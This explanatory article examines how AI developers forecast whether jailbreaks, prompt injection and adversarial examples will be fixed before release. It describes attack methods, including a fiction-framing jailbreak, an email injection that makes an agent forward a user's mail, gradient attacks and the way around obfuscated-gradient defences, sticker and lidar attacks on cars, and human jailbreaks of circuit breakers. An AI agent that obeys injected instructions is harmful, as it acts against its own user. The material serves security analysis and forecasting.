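# How AI labs forecast whether a known vulnerability will be fixed before release

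## What it means to predict that a weakness will be fixed in time

AI developers often know of a weakness in a system long before releasing the system. Researchers publish an attack on one generation of models, and the same attack or a close variant works on the next. A developer preparing a release has to judge whether a fix will arrive in time, and what to do if it will not. Judging whether the fix will arrive in time is a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. The forecast needs careful wording because "weakness", "fixed" and "release" can each mean several things.

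### Three vulnerability classes

The main known weaknesses fall into three vulnerability classes. A vulnerability class is a family of attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness, so blocking one attack does not remove the others.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, for instance, may cause an image classifier to switch its label from panda to gibbon. The attacker can be anyone able to alter what the system sees, including a passer-by who puts stickers on a road sign, and the victim is whoever relies on the system's reading. The machine-learning security researcher Jagielski (2025) observed in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* that researchers in the field have long focused on self-driving cars because a mistake there could do enormous harm.

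A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. For example, a model might refuse to write a script for a deceptive phone call about polling places, but supply it when the user asks for a scene in a novel in which a character makes the call. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this on Claude Mythos 5.1, the model took part in the fiction but left out the script. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for a wide range of blocked behaviour.

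In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of messages to an outside address. When the user asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending mail) to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages. Because the user is the victim rather than the attacker, the developer can't respond by closing the attacker's account, as it can with a customer who keeps jailbreaking its model.

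### Five meanings of "solved"

People who call one of these weaknesses solved may mean any of at least five things.

1. **No successful attack is known.** The claim usually covers one grade of attack. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which leaves room for lesser ones.
2. **The attack success rate is below a threshold.** This rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attack works. The two shares can differ widely.
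3. **Attacks cost more than they are worth.** An attack exists, but finding it takes more skill, time or money than the attacker would gain.
4. **A successful attack can do little harm.** According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, a researcher from the software-security foundation OWASP took this line on prompt injection. He urged developers to look beyond prevention and constrain what a hijacked agent can do.
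5. **Security is proved under stated assumptions.** The usual comparison is with databases. A programmer who keeps a database command separate from the text that users type in, by a technique called parameterised queries, shuts out one old family of attacks altogether. Willison (2025), a software developer, argued that it is reasonable to want a fix of that kind for prompt injection, one that works every time when people apply it correctly, and that a defence effective 99% of the time is not one.

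Claude Fable 5 met some of these standards and failed others in the same month. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026 with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1.

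*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of the episode. Fable 5 had failed the first standard for jailbreaks in general but passed it for universal jailbreaks, since nobody had yet found one. It passed the second standard for one technique, because a newly trained safeguard classifier (a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs) blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic called successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce" but did not quantify the effort. Its main argument, which concerned harm, was that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. As for proof, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

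This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, though it adds that government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The episode does show how much a judgment about a vulnerability can depend on the standard used. A bypass existed, and Anthropic asked whether it gave an attacker anything new. The company noted that the industry has no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity, and proposed four criteria: capability gain and breadth, which measure how much the attacker gets, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which measure how little work it takes. The new classifier used in the repair also flagged more harmless coding requests.

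The success rate depends on the test as well as the model, although it looks like the easiest of the five standards to write into a forecast because it is a number. VentureBeat took two results from the figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface by clicking and typing, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

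Even an attack success rate of zero needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attack worked against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. The article notes that this held only with a protective mode switched on. Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios in the same test without safeguards. The sample size also limits what a zero can show. If an attacker fails in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 129 scenarios that is 2.3%, and this limit applies only to scenarios like the ones in the test.

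The attacker's method matters as much as the setting. Anthropic warns that fixed lists of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and its results for Claude Fable 5.1 support this. On a benchmark of 1,804 recorded attacks, the chance of success within 15 attempts was 0.3% in coding tasks. An automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios, also in coding, succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts and broke 31 of 40 scenarios at least once in 200 tries. Anthropic describes the second test as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker would not know the target so well. With an extra layer of detectors, the automated attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and broke 18 of the 40 scenarios.

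A published attack success rate can also change. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reported a rate of 0.56% for that model in this kind of coding test, with extended reasoning on. The later card for Fable 5.1 reported 2.68% for Opus 5, again with 40 scenarios and the same attacking tool. The testing firm had corrected a labelling error in the meantime, but the error concerned runs without extended reasoning, so it does not explain the change. A forecast that "the attack success rate will be below 1%" would have been correct according to the first card and wrong according to the second. Its resolution criteria, the rules for judging afterwards whether it came true, would have to specify the setting, the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in force.

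### Why a small rate can be large in use

The number of attempts deserves separate treatment, because intuition handles it badly. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

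| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A developer can also solve the formula for p to find the rate it needs. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, p must be below roughly 1 in 100,000.

Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but less steeply than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong prompt injections of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula would predict 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred because it assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not.

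If an attacker does not care which agents are hijacked, the relevant figure is the expected number of successes, which is k times p whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, Fable 5.1's single-attempt score on the fixed benchmark, a malicious email read by a million agents would hijack a thousand of them on average. Prompt injection suits this kind of attack because the attacker can send the same text to any number of inboxes at almost no cost.

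### Release comes in stages

"Before release" is as vague as "solved". A system usually reaches people in steps, and each step changes who can attack it and whether the developer can still repair it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, when the company keeps a model in a sealed test environment, from internal deployment and then external deployment. Dividing external deployment further helps with forecasting and gives four stages at which people use a model.

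The first stage is use by the developer's own staff. Few of them will want to jailbreak the model, though a prompt injection can still reach it through any web page or email it reads. The second stage is use by partners, whom the developer chooses and can hold to terms. General release opens the system to anyone, including hostile users, but the developer still runs it on its own computers and can add a safeguard overnight. The developer loses that control if it publishes the weights, the parameters that make up the model. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model, and a later fix does not reach the copies already made.

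One weakness can therefore have several deadlines. On the day Fable 5 went on general release, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic could release Mythos 5 with only part of a safeguard that Fable 5 needed. OpenAI worked to the same kind of deadline with an automated attacker that it trained to probe its own models. *GPT-Red* (2026) gives the purpose as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before wider deployment".

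### A race between two dates

Once the developer has decided what counts as a fix and which stage counts as release, the forecast is an estimate of how likely the fix is to come before the release. The dates of both are uncertain.

Take a developer in January with a known weakness and a product due around the middle of the year. The probabilities below are invented.

| Release date | Chance of release then | Chance a fix exists by then | Product |
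|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| End of September | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
| End of December | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Adding the last column gives a 30.5% chance that the fix arrives in time. A forecaster who looked only at the most likely release date would have answered 20%, ignoring the extra time that a delay could allow for the fix. The sum assumes that the fix date and the release date are unrelated. If trouble with the fix delays the release, late releases will tend to have the hardest problems, and the true figure will be lower.

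A forecast can change the release plan, and so change the chance of a fix in time. If the managers find 30% tolerable and commit to June, the chance drops to 20%. If the figure alarms them and they decide to hold the product until the fix is ready or the year ends, whichever comes first, the chance rises to 50%. If they decide to wait as long as it takes, the fix is certain to precede the release, and only the release date is uncertain, with an even chance that nothing ships this year. The prospects for the fix are the same in all three cases, and the forecaster's 30% was a sound estimate for the original plan.

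For this reason the third column is more useful than the total. It gives the chance of a fix by each possible release date (20% if release comes at the end of June, for example). These forecasts stay valid when the schedule moves, and managers can decide separately whether waiting is worthwhile. The forecasts can still change if they lead a company to put more people on the problem. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

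### Explicit, conditional and implied forecasts

An explicit forecast gives a probability and a date. Similar statements often lack one of these, or predict something related to the fix rather than the fix itself. Jagielski asked 22 researchers, many of them from leading AI companies, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected in 2025. One guessed less than $10 million in damage. Another predicted that no prompt injection in the wild would be reported in two major publications. Anyone could check the second prediction in January 2026, but neither researcher gave a probability, and both forecast harm rather than a fix.

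OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject is looser. In a December 2025 post about defending its browser agent, which VentureBeat quotes, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The statement has no end date, so a complete fix could refute it but no event could confirm it. Because of the word "fully", it would also still hold if prompt injection became rare, expensive or nearly harmless.

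A conditional forecast, or more often a conditional commitment, ties release to a safeguard and leaves the date open. Such rules appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The wait under such a condition can be short. Anthropic at first held that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a Mythos-class model, but it put a version on general release less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Such a rule is only as strict as its test for "sufficient" safeguards, and Anthropic both wanted to release the model and built the safeguards.

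Outsiders have to infer the third kind of forecast from what a developer does. A developer that releases an agent with a known weakness has in effect judged the remaining risk acceptable, but an outsider cannot tell whether it expects a quick fix, few attacks or little damage. Jagielski met the same difficulty in his poll. He could remember only one participant who had mentioned defences, and he read the silence as an "implicit" prediction that 2025 would bring no bulletproof solution. He then gave reasons to doubt that reading. The participants might have thought that no defence would exist, or that one would exist but companies would not deploy it. The question itself may also have led them to leave out defences, since the worst attack of the year will probably hit a poorly defended system, however good the best defence is.

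OpenAI's "unlikely" and Anthropic's "probably impossible" are forecasts without a percentage or a date. The percentages in Anthropic's system cards are attack success rates, which describe how a model did when it was tested, not how it will do later. The headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also use words, grading dangers from misaligned models as "unlikely" or "very unlikely", but these grades estimate risk, not when a fix will come. The companies may well put numbers on fixes in other documents or in private. But nobody can score a forecast of "unlikely", because one reader will take it to mean 5% and another 30%.

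## Adversarial examples: a forecasting contest and the cars that were released anyway

Adversarial examples have a longer record than jailbreaks or prompt injection, and that record includes a rare forecast with numbers, deadlines and prize money. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict how well image classifiers would resist adversarial examples over the next four years. The forecasters expected more progress in the first year than researchers made. Meanwhile, companies put driverless cars on public roads without waiting for a fix, and the weakness has so far caused little recorded harm there.

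### How the benchmark works

The contest used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Each shows one of ten kinds of thing, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. Good classifiers label nearly all of the unaltered photographs correctly. In the robustness test, an attacker can first change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Write x for the picture, y for its true label, f for the classifier and δ for the alteration. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the classifier's error, L, as large as possible:

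maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than 8/255.

The usual attack changes a picture in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the error fastest, and moves each pixel slightly that way. The attacker then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after all four.

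The AutoAttack test gives the attacker full access to the classifier, which few real attackers would have. It also leaves out stickers, odd angles and bad light. The score is an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks published classifiers by the share of attacked pictures they label correctly. An ordinary classifier on the list labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

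### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's research group recruited between 60 and 70 forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. For each of four benchmarks, they gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Such platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark across all four years, or roughly $20 per forecaster for each benchmark and year.

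The central forecasts for June 2022 compare with the results as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacked | Resistance to adversarial examples | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | School, college and professional knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |

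The robustness benchmark was the only one to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

The 66.6% robustness result matches a RobustBench entry from March 2021, five months before the contest began. The forecasters expected a gain of about four points, but according to the leaderboard's dates, nobody improved on that entry before the deadline.

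| Year | Best robust accuracy by the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The forecasters were cautious compared with the recent trend. The record had risen by more than 22 percentage points in the three years to March 2021, and extending that trend in a straight line would have put it at about 76% by June 2022. A forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

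One benchmark over one year is enough to show that informed people with money at stake can expect a fix to advance faster than it does, but it is weak evidence of how badly calibrated they were. The robustness forecast was one of the better ones, judged by whether the result fell within the range the forecasters considered plausible. It did, though towards the edge of their distribution, while the results for MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90% intervals.

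The date of the deadline also matters. Records rise in jumps, and June 2022 fell in a flat stretch for adversarial robustness. The record did pass the forecast level of 70.4%, but not until 2023, with an entry that scored 70.69%. The mathematics result was even more sensitive to timing. Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts fell due. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the mathematics forecast would also have been too high, and half the contrast between capabilities and safety would have disappeared.

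The answer to the forecasting question could also have depended on whether it asked for the highest AutoAttack score or the highest score that survived further attack. A defence published at NeurIPS 2021 has an AutoAttack score of 71.28% on RobustBench, above the forecast. Its best known robust accuracy is only 64.20%, because pictures made to fool the model it was built on also fooled the defence.

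Steinhardt reviewed the contest's second year in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), which concentrates on MATH and MMLU. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU had again been far too low, and Steinhardt ranked them last among the groups he compared, behind the Metaculus crowd and AI experts in a separate tournament. The original robustness forecast therefore came from a pool that was weak on AI questions in general. Better forecasters might have done better on robustness, but the contest results are not enough to tell. Steinhardt wanted to measure progress, and no developer had made a release depend on the result.

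### Why a cautious forecast had history behind it

A forecaster in 2021 could have started with how earlier defences against adversarial examples had fared. Researchers had been proposing new defences for years, and other researchers had kept breaking them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives the counts from three well-known rounds.

| Defences examined | Number broken |
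|---|---|
| Ten methods for detecting adversarial examples | 10 |
| Nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference | 7 |
| Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 | 13 |

Together, 30 of the 32 defences failed. Researchers choose which defences to attack and may pick those that look weak, so this doesn't mean that any new defence has a 94% chance of failing. But the ICLR 2018 figure covers a whole batch of accepted work, and seven failures in nine is still a high rate.

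*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye and two colleagues, explains why so many defences failed at once. The step-by-step attack needs a usable gradient, and some defences spoil it, for example by adding a processing step that is random or has no gradient. The attack then fails to find pictures that fool the classifier, so the defence looks strong even though such pictures still exist. Athalye and his colleagues developed three ways around the problem. One was to replace the added step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then test the resulting picture on the real defence.

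After 2018, researchers proposing new defences knew they had to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and his colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each needs tuning to its target.

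Forecasters still have reason to discount the score reported for a defence by its own developers. On RobustBench, MeanSparse has an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, which would put it first. A stronger attack, using the same kind of smooth approximation that Athalye and his colleagues introduced, lowered its score to 73.10% and moved it to second place. Four published defences further down the list have robust accuracy below 2%.

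One approach, adversarial training, did hold up. The developer attacks the training pictures while the classifier is learning and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked versions. Nearly all the progress in the table of yearly records comes from refining this idea, with larger models and more training pictures. However, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training scales poorly with model size, and protection against one kind of alteration does not carry over to others.

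Certified defences also offer a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the label, but that size is typically smaller than what a person would notice. One classifier on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, so it meets the strictest standard of "solved" for about a third of the pictures. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, which makes it useless for most purposes.

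### A formula for robustness, and its ceiling

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether larger models and more data would be enough to fix the problem for CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training.

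For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, the formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and L is the loss, a measure of error on ordinary and attacked pictures together. A larger model shrinks the first term, and more pictures shrink the second. Nothing in the formula shrinks the 0.48.

Training takes about C = 7,822 × N × D operations. If a developer splits a budget optimally between model size and data, both shrinking terms fall in proportion to C^−0.12, where 0.12 comes from 0.24 × 0.23 / (0.24 + 0.23). Ten times the computation therefore removes only about a quarter of the reducible error, and halving that error takes more than 350 times the computation.

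Bartoldson and his colleagues converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

With unlimited computation and perfect data, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy rises to a predicted ceiling of just under 90%. Real generators are imperfect, which raises the last term to about 0.56 for one of the best used. The same line then gives a ceiling of about 84%.

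Their best classifier had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, some of them repeated. After the adjustment for picture quality, the three terms of its predicted loss are roughly 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, which add up to 0.69. The line converts this loss to an accuracy of 74%, and the classifier scored 73.71% on AutoAttack. Scaling cannot reduce the 0.56 term, which is four-fifths of the predicted loss.

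The formula can also be used to estimate how much computation further gains would require. The record run used a little over 10^21 operations. At 10^25 operations, about 7,000 times as many, the formula predicts accuracy of around 80% with data of the same quality. Bartoldson and his colleagues estimated that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

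They also estimated human accuracy. Their best classifier had failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, and three people labelled those with an average accuracy of about 64%. If the three people had also labelled all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The explanation was that the attack had changed some pictures so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Bartoldson and his colleagues judged 727 pictures invalid for this reason. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. Others had become convincing pictures of something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the classifier's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

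If a forecasting question asked when robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would pass 95%, that might never happen, even if someone built a classifier as reliable as a person, because some sensible answers would still count as mistakes on the benchmark.

The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people tested belonged to the research team. They also saw images designed to fool the classifier, not people, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against images designed to fool them. The predicted ceiling comes from extending a curve far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and those runs covered one family of classifiers and one style of training. It is best read as a forecast that scaling will not fix the weakness if researchers keep to present methods. Bartoldson and his colleagues themselves called for better training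 algorithms and a better definition of the attack.

So far the forecast has held. The best score on RobustBench as of April 2026 was still their 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists their classifier first for CIFAR-10. Two years without a new record is consistent with the prediction that further gains would be impractically expensive, but it is equally consistent with researchers losing interest in the benchmark.

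A second drawback of robustness is lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10 under this attack limit, no robust classifier was as accurate as its ordinary counterpart on unaltered pictures, and the directly matched ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate. A company preparing a release has to weigh that certain loss of accuracy against the risk of an attack that may never happen.

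### The dispute over road signs

Driverless cars were the obvious place for adversarial examples to do damage, but attackers have less control over the input to a car than over the input to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They can change the exact pixel values the classifier receives, but to attack a car they have to change an object in the street, which the car's camera then sees from a changing distance and angle.

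In 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that these examples might not endanger self-driving cars, because a moving car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles. They printed altered pictures of stop signs and tested them under these varied conditions. The neural network read most of the views correctly, and a sign that fooled it at one distance usually failed at others. They forecast that if nobody could build a sign that fooled the network under most viewing conditions, adversarial examples would probably be a curiosity with few practical effects.

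Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers for a real stop sign, with a pattern chosen to work across many distances and angles. In every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, the target classifier mistook the stop sign for the other sign the researchers had chosen.

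Lu and his colleagues replied that Eykholt's group had attacked a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. They also pointed out that standard detectors still recognised the stickered signs. In a second study in 2018, Eykholt's group attacked a detector and made it miss altered stop signs in most frames, both outdoors and in the laboratory, so by then the condition in Lu's forecast had clearly failed.

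None of these experiments involved a complete commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not transfer from one system to another. The overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

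One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they have recognised a stop sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed that spot. An attacker must therefore hide the sign in frame after frame. If an attack works in 84.8% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of fooling the system in 20 consecutive frames is 0.848^20, or about 4%. Real frames resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher, but an attack with a high success rate on single frames can still be weak against the car.

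Memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. If a fake works in 5% of frames, the chance that it works at least once in 20 frames is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. After one success, the system may remember a sign that was never there. Developers can require several sightings before the system accepts a sign, but it will then recognize real signs more slowly.

### Why so little harm followed

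Lu's group turned out roughly right about the practical effect, though for different reasons than it gave. The attacks became good enough to fool image recognition under many viewing conditions, but image recognition is only one part of a driverless car.

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Stickers that confuse a camera don't change a truck's radar echo or its shape in the lidar data. They can still change the apparent meaning of a sign, which depends mostly on what is painted on it. If a detailed map already shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can expect one there even when the camera misses it. The car also tracks other vehicles and pedestrians from moment to moment, so one misread sign doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

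The attackers' motives matter at least as much. An attacker makes no money by altering a sign and has to go there in person and risk arrest. Someone who wants to cause a crash can steal the stop sign or cover it with a bag, which endangers human drivers too and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Under the earlier standards for "solved", the attack exists but is usually not worth the effort and risk.

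A car maker would have found a more robust classifier unattractive. If robustness reduced accuracy on road signs as it did on CIFAR-10, the car would misread more of the ordinary signs it passes all day in exchange for protection against altered signs it may never encounter.

In Waymo's own published safety analyses, which cover more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still have ordinary failures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses.

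The injury figures combine all causes, so they cannot show how well the cars would withstand an attack. Altered signs might cause few crashes because the cars rarely meet them or because the cars usually handle them safely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a car meets one maliciously altered sign every 50 million miles. Over 100 million miles, the fleet would meet about two. Even if both caused an injury, two extra crashes would hardly change the average, so the cars could be almost defenceless against altered signs without it being visible in the injury figures.

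A determined attacker could change the first factor by placing many signs, choosing junctions where the map is out of date or the view is poor, and practising on a similar car beforehand. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a trick that works on one may work on hundreds. The extra sensors would make the attack harder, but researchers have also fooled lidar with well-timed laser pulses, and an attacker can target two sensors at once.

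By releasing the cars, their operators implicitly forecast that such people would be rare and that the other layers would catch most of their attempts. The operators also kept some ways to recover if the forecast was wrong. Waymo opened its service city by city, and it can update its software or take cars off the road. To estimate the chance that an attack causes a crash, an operator has to stage attacks on its own cars, because miles of normal driving don't measure it. Such tests need people who know the sensors, the maps and the software, and would resemble the attacks Tramèr's group made on the thirteen image defences.

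## Jailbreaks: public predictions that they would be solved by a given date

In 2024 and 2025, researchers and forecasters publicly predicted when someone would fix jailbreaks or prompt injection. Unlike the contest on image classifiers, these forecasts had no agreed test, so much depended on the wording and on who would judge the outcome. None concerned the release of a particular product. Meanwhile, other researchers attacked the defences that had raised hopes, and their results are the best evidence of how the forecasts turned out.

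### Circuit breakers

The most optimistic prediction came after Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced a method called circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still answer them if an attacker gets past the refusal. The new method was meant to disrupt the harmful answer itself.

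They worked on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. One collection of training text held harmful answers, and another held mostly ordinary conversations. The training minimises

a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖g − g′‖.

Here h and h′ are the activations on a harmful answer in the original and the altered model, and g and g′ are the same for ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model out of the internal state that produces harmful text, and the second keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the original. The weight a starts high and b starts near zero, and they are equal by the end of training. When the altered model starts on a harmful answer, its output tends to break down into gibberish.

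Zou and his colleagues expected the method to work even against attacks not yet invented, because it targets the answer regardless of the request that led to it. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, under nine attacks and once without an attack. Across the ten tests, the method cut the average share of harmful requests that the model answered from 38.1% to 3.8%. For Cygnet, a version with further controls, the share was zero in nine of the ten tests. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

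### A market on "solved in principle"

Davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cited the paper when he wrote on Twitter that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of 2024. Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's co-authors, was more guarded. When a critic gave a 20% chance that nobody would find a jailbreak within three months, Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, replied that such a result would be the most amazing advance in robustness ever, and that his own team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week.

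John David Pressman (2024) turned davidad's announcement into a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. He called it *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* and set the end of 2024 as the deadline. Pressman doubted that companies would deploy a fix straight away, because jailbreaks did little damage at the time and users disliked heavy restrictions, so he asked what experts would believe instead.

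The answer would be Yes if three experts of davidad's standing publicly said before the end of the year that they believed the problem was solved in principle. "Solved" meant, roughly, that a company could offer a model with dangerous capabilities online and reliably expect users not to access those capabilities. Pressman named nine people whose statements would count, including himself and davidad, and allowed for others.

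About two weeks before the deadline, after 95 people had traded, the market price was 4%. No later test suggests that this was too low. In June, a forecaster could have estimated about 6% from the record of image defences, since 30 out of 32 had failed. One commenter on the market thought that record was a poor guide because language models seemed much easier to protect than image classifiers.

The rule made the outcome depend on opinion rather than on whether the problem was fixed. The outcome could have been Yes if three enthusiasts called it solved while jailbreaks still worked, or No if a real fix came in November but the experts waited for more tests before speaking.

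Traders also had to guess what Pressman would accept. One asked whether banning everyone who attempted a jailbreak would count as solving the problem. Pressman answered that people in AI safety usually reject this solution because they worry that a single success could be disastrous, but he thought bans might work if attacks rarely succeeded. After another commenter pointed out that Cygnet refused to explain how to grow roses, Pressman agreed that the model had to be as usable as people would expect of something like ChatGPT. He made these clarifications after trading had begun, so early and late traders were betting on slightly different questions.

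Pressman and davidad, both possible judges, held Yes shares and so had a stake in the outcome. Another person on the list had wanted to bet No but stayed out to avoid a conflict of interest, so the price did not reflect that person's informed opinion. Pressman offered to sell his shares and promised to write a full blog post if his own endorsement decided the question. He also pointed out that little money was involved, between 25 cents and five dollars.

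### Human testers and a prize contest

By then, skilled people had already attacked circuit breakers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the data company Scale AI with 240 harmful requests. Up to three experienced testers worked on each request, with 30 minutes apiece to get a full answer through an ordinary chat window. An answer counted only if a human reviewer and an AI classifier both judged it harmful.

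The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against the basic circuit-breaker model, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4%. A successful attack took about 14 minutes on average against the basic model and 16.5 minutes against Cygnet. The tests on Cygnet ended on August 7, 2024, about two months after the paper came out.

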